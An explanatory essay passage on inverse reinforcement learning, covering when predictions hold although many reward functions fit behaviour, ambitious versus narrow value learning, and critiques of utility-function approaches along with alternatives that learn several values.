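An observer doesn't always need to know a person's reward function to predict their choices. Suppose the owner of the two bars starts charging a fee for the left door, which lowers the person's reward for going left by 1. If we subtract 1 from the left door's reward in each of the three reward functions that fitted the original choices, all three predict that the person will go left 48 percent of the time.

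This works because the three rewards differ only by potential shaping, and adding the same fee to each doesn't change that. *Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) gives general conditions for deciding which predictions the data support even when many rewards fit, and illustrates them with firms entering a market and farmers choosing how to use their land.

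*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* can use log π to compare policies for a similar reason. Starting at the noodle bar, always going left has a return of 10 under the person's real reward, and always going right has a return of 1. Under log π, the returns are −3.4 and −12.4. The difference is 9 in both cases, because shaping changes every policy's return from a given starting state by the same amount.

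Both results require the transition probabilities to stay the same. After the doors are swapped, log π still gives always going left a value 9 higher, when its true value is 9 lower. The observer must also know what the fee is worth to the person in units of σ. If the fee is a dollar, the observer needs evidence about how the person responds to prices. The guarantees solve the problem of too many rewards fitting the behavior, but they assume that the soft-max model and the discount factor are right.

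An observer could first list the decisions that depend on whether the recovered reward is the person's utility function. If every reward that fits the observed behavior gives the same prediction, the observer doesn't need to choose between them. For example, someone setting a fee may need no further assumptions about the reward, while someone redesigning the building does.

### Whether to look for a utility function at all

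How closely a recovered reward must match a person's preferences depends on what it is for. Skalse points out that when IRL is used to imitate someone, the inferred preferences don't have to be that person's own, as long as they help the machine imitate. Their accuracy matters a great deal when the aim is to find out what the person wants.

The most demanding aim is *ambitious value learning*, which seeks a utility function good enough for a powerful machine to maximise in any situation. In 2015 Paul Christiano contrasted this with *narrow value learning*, which seeks to learn what someone wants in a particular task. The case for the ambitious version is that a very capable machine will face situations its users never imagined, which a list of their current tasks won't cover. But the results about misspecification also matter most here, because the machine would rely on the reward in situations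 far from the data, and maximising it would favour the policies that it overrates.

Mistakes can matter less when inferring a narrow reward, one that covers only a particular task. The reward in Google Maps only has to lead to good route suggestions, which drivers can ignore. However, much of what people want in a particular task is a means to something else, so a narrow reward will often treat a means as an end, which is the error Marklund and colleagues warn about. A narrow reward is safest when the task is short and the person can stop the machine or give it something else to do.

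Some researchers think a utility function is the wrong thing to look for. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences leave out much of what people mean when they call something kind or unfair, that people may hold values they can't compare, and that a rational person needn't maximise expected utility. For example, someone choosing between careers in music and law may find neither better. If the two were exactly equal, a small rise in a lawyer's pay should settle the matter, but often it doesn't. This violates the completeness axiom, so no vNM utility function represents the person's preferences. An observer who used the soft-max rule would see choices split almost evenly between the two careers, both before and after the pay rise, and would wrongly conclude that the person was nearly indifferent.

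Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate these standards. This avoids having to find anyone's complete utility function. An assistant would still need some narrow inference to work out what its user wants from a given request.

A less radical alternative is to replace the single reward with a separate reward for each of several values, which for a driver might be speed, comfort and low emissions. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) do this in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method uses comparisons and demonstrations to learn how well each action serves each value and how much weight each person gives that value. They tested it on simulated firefighters and on simulated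 drivers in a road network based on Shanghai's.

Separate values make the result easier to check, because a driver can say whether comfort matters to them more than speed. They also avoid averaging over people who disagree. But someone has to name the values in advance, and values that usually go together are hard to separate. If the fastest route is almost always the one with the lowest emissions, a driver's choices reveal little about whether they care about speed or emissions. Once the weights are known, the weighted sum is again a single reward for each person. It can't represent the would-be musician who finds neither career better, and if the weights are the same on every date, it can't represent someone whose priorities change.
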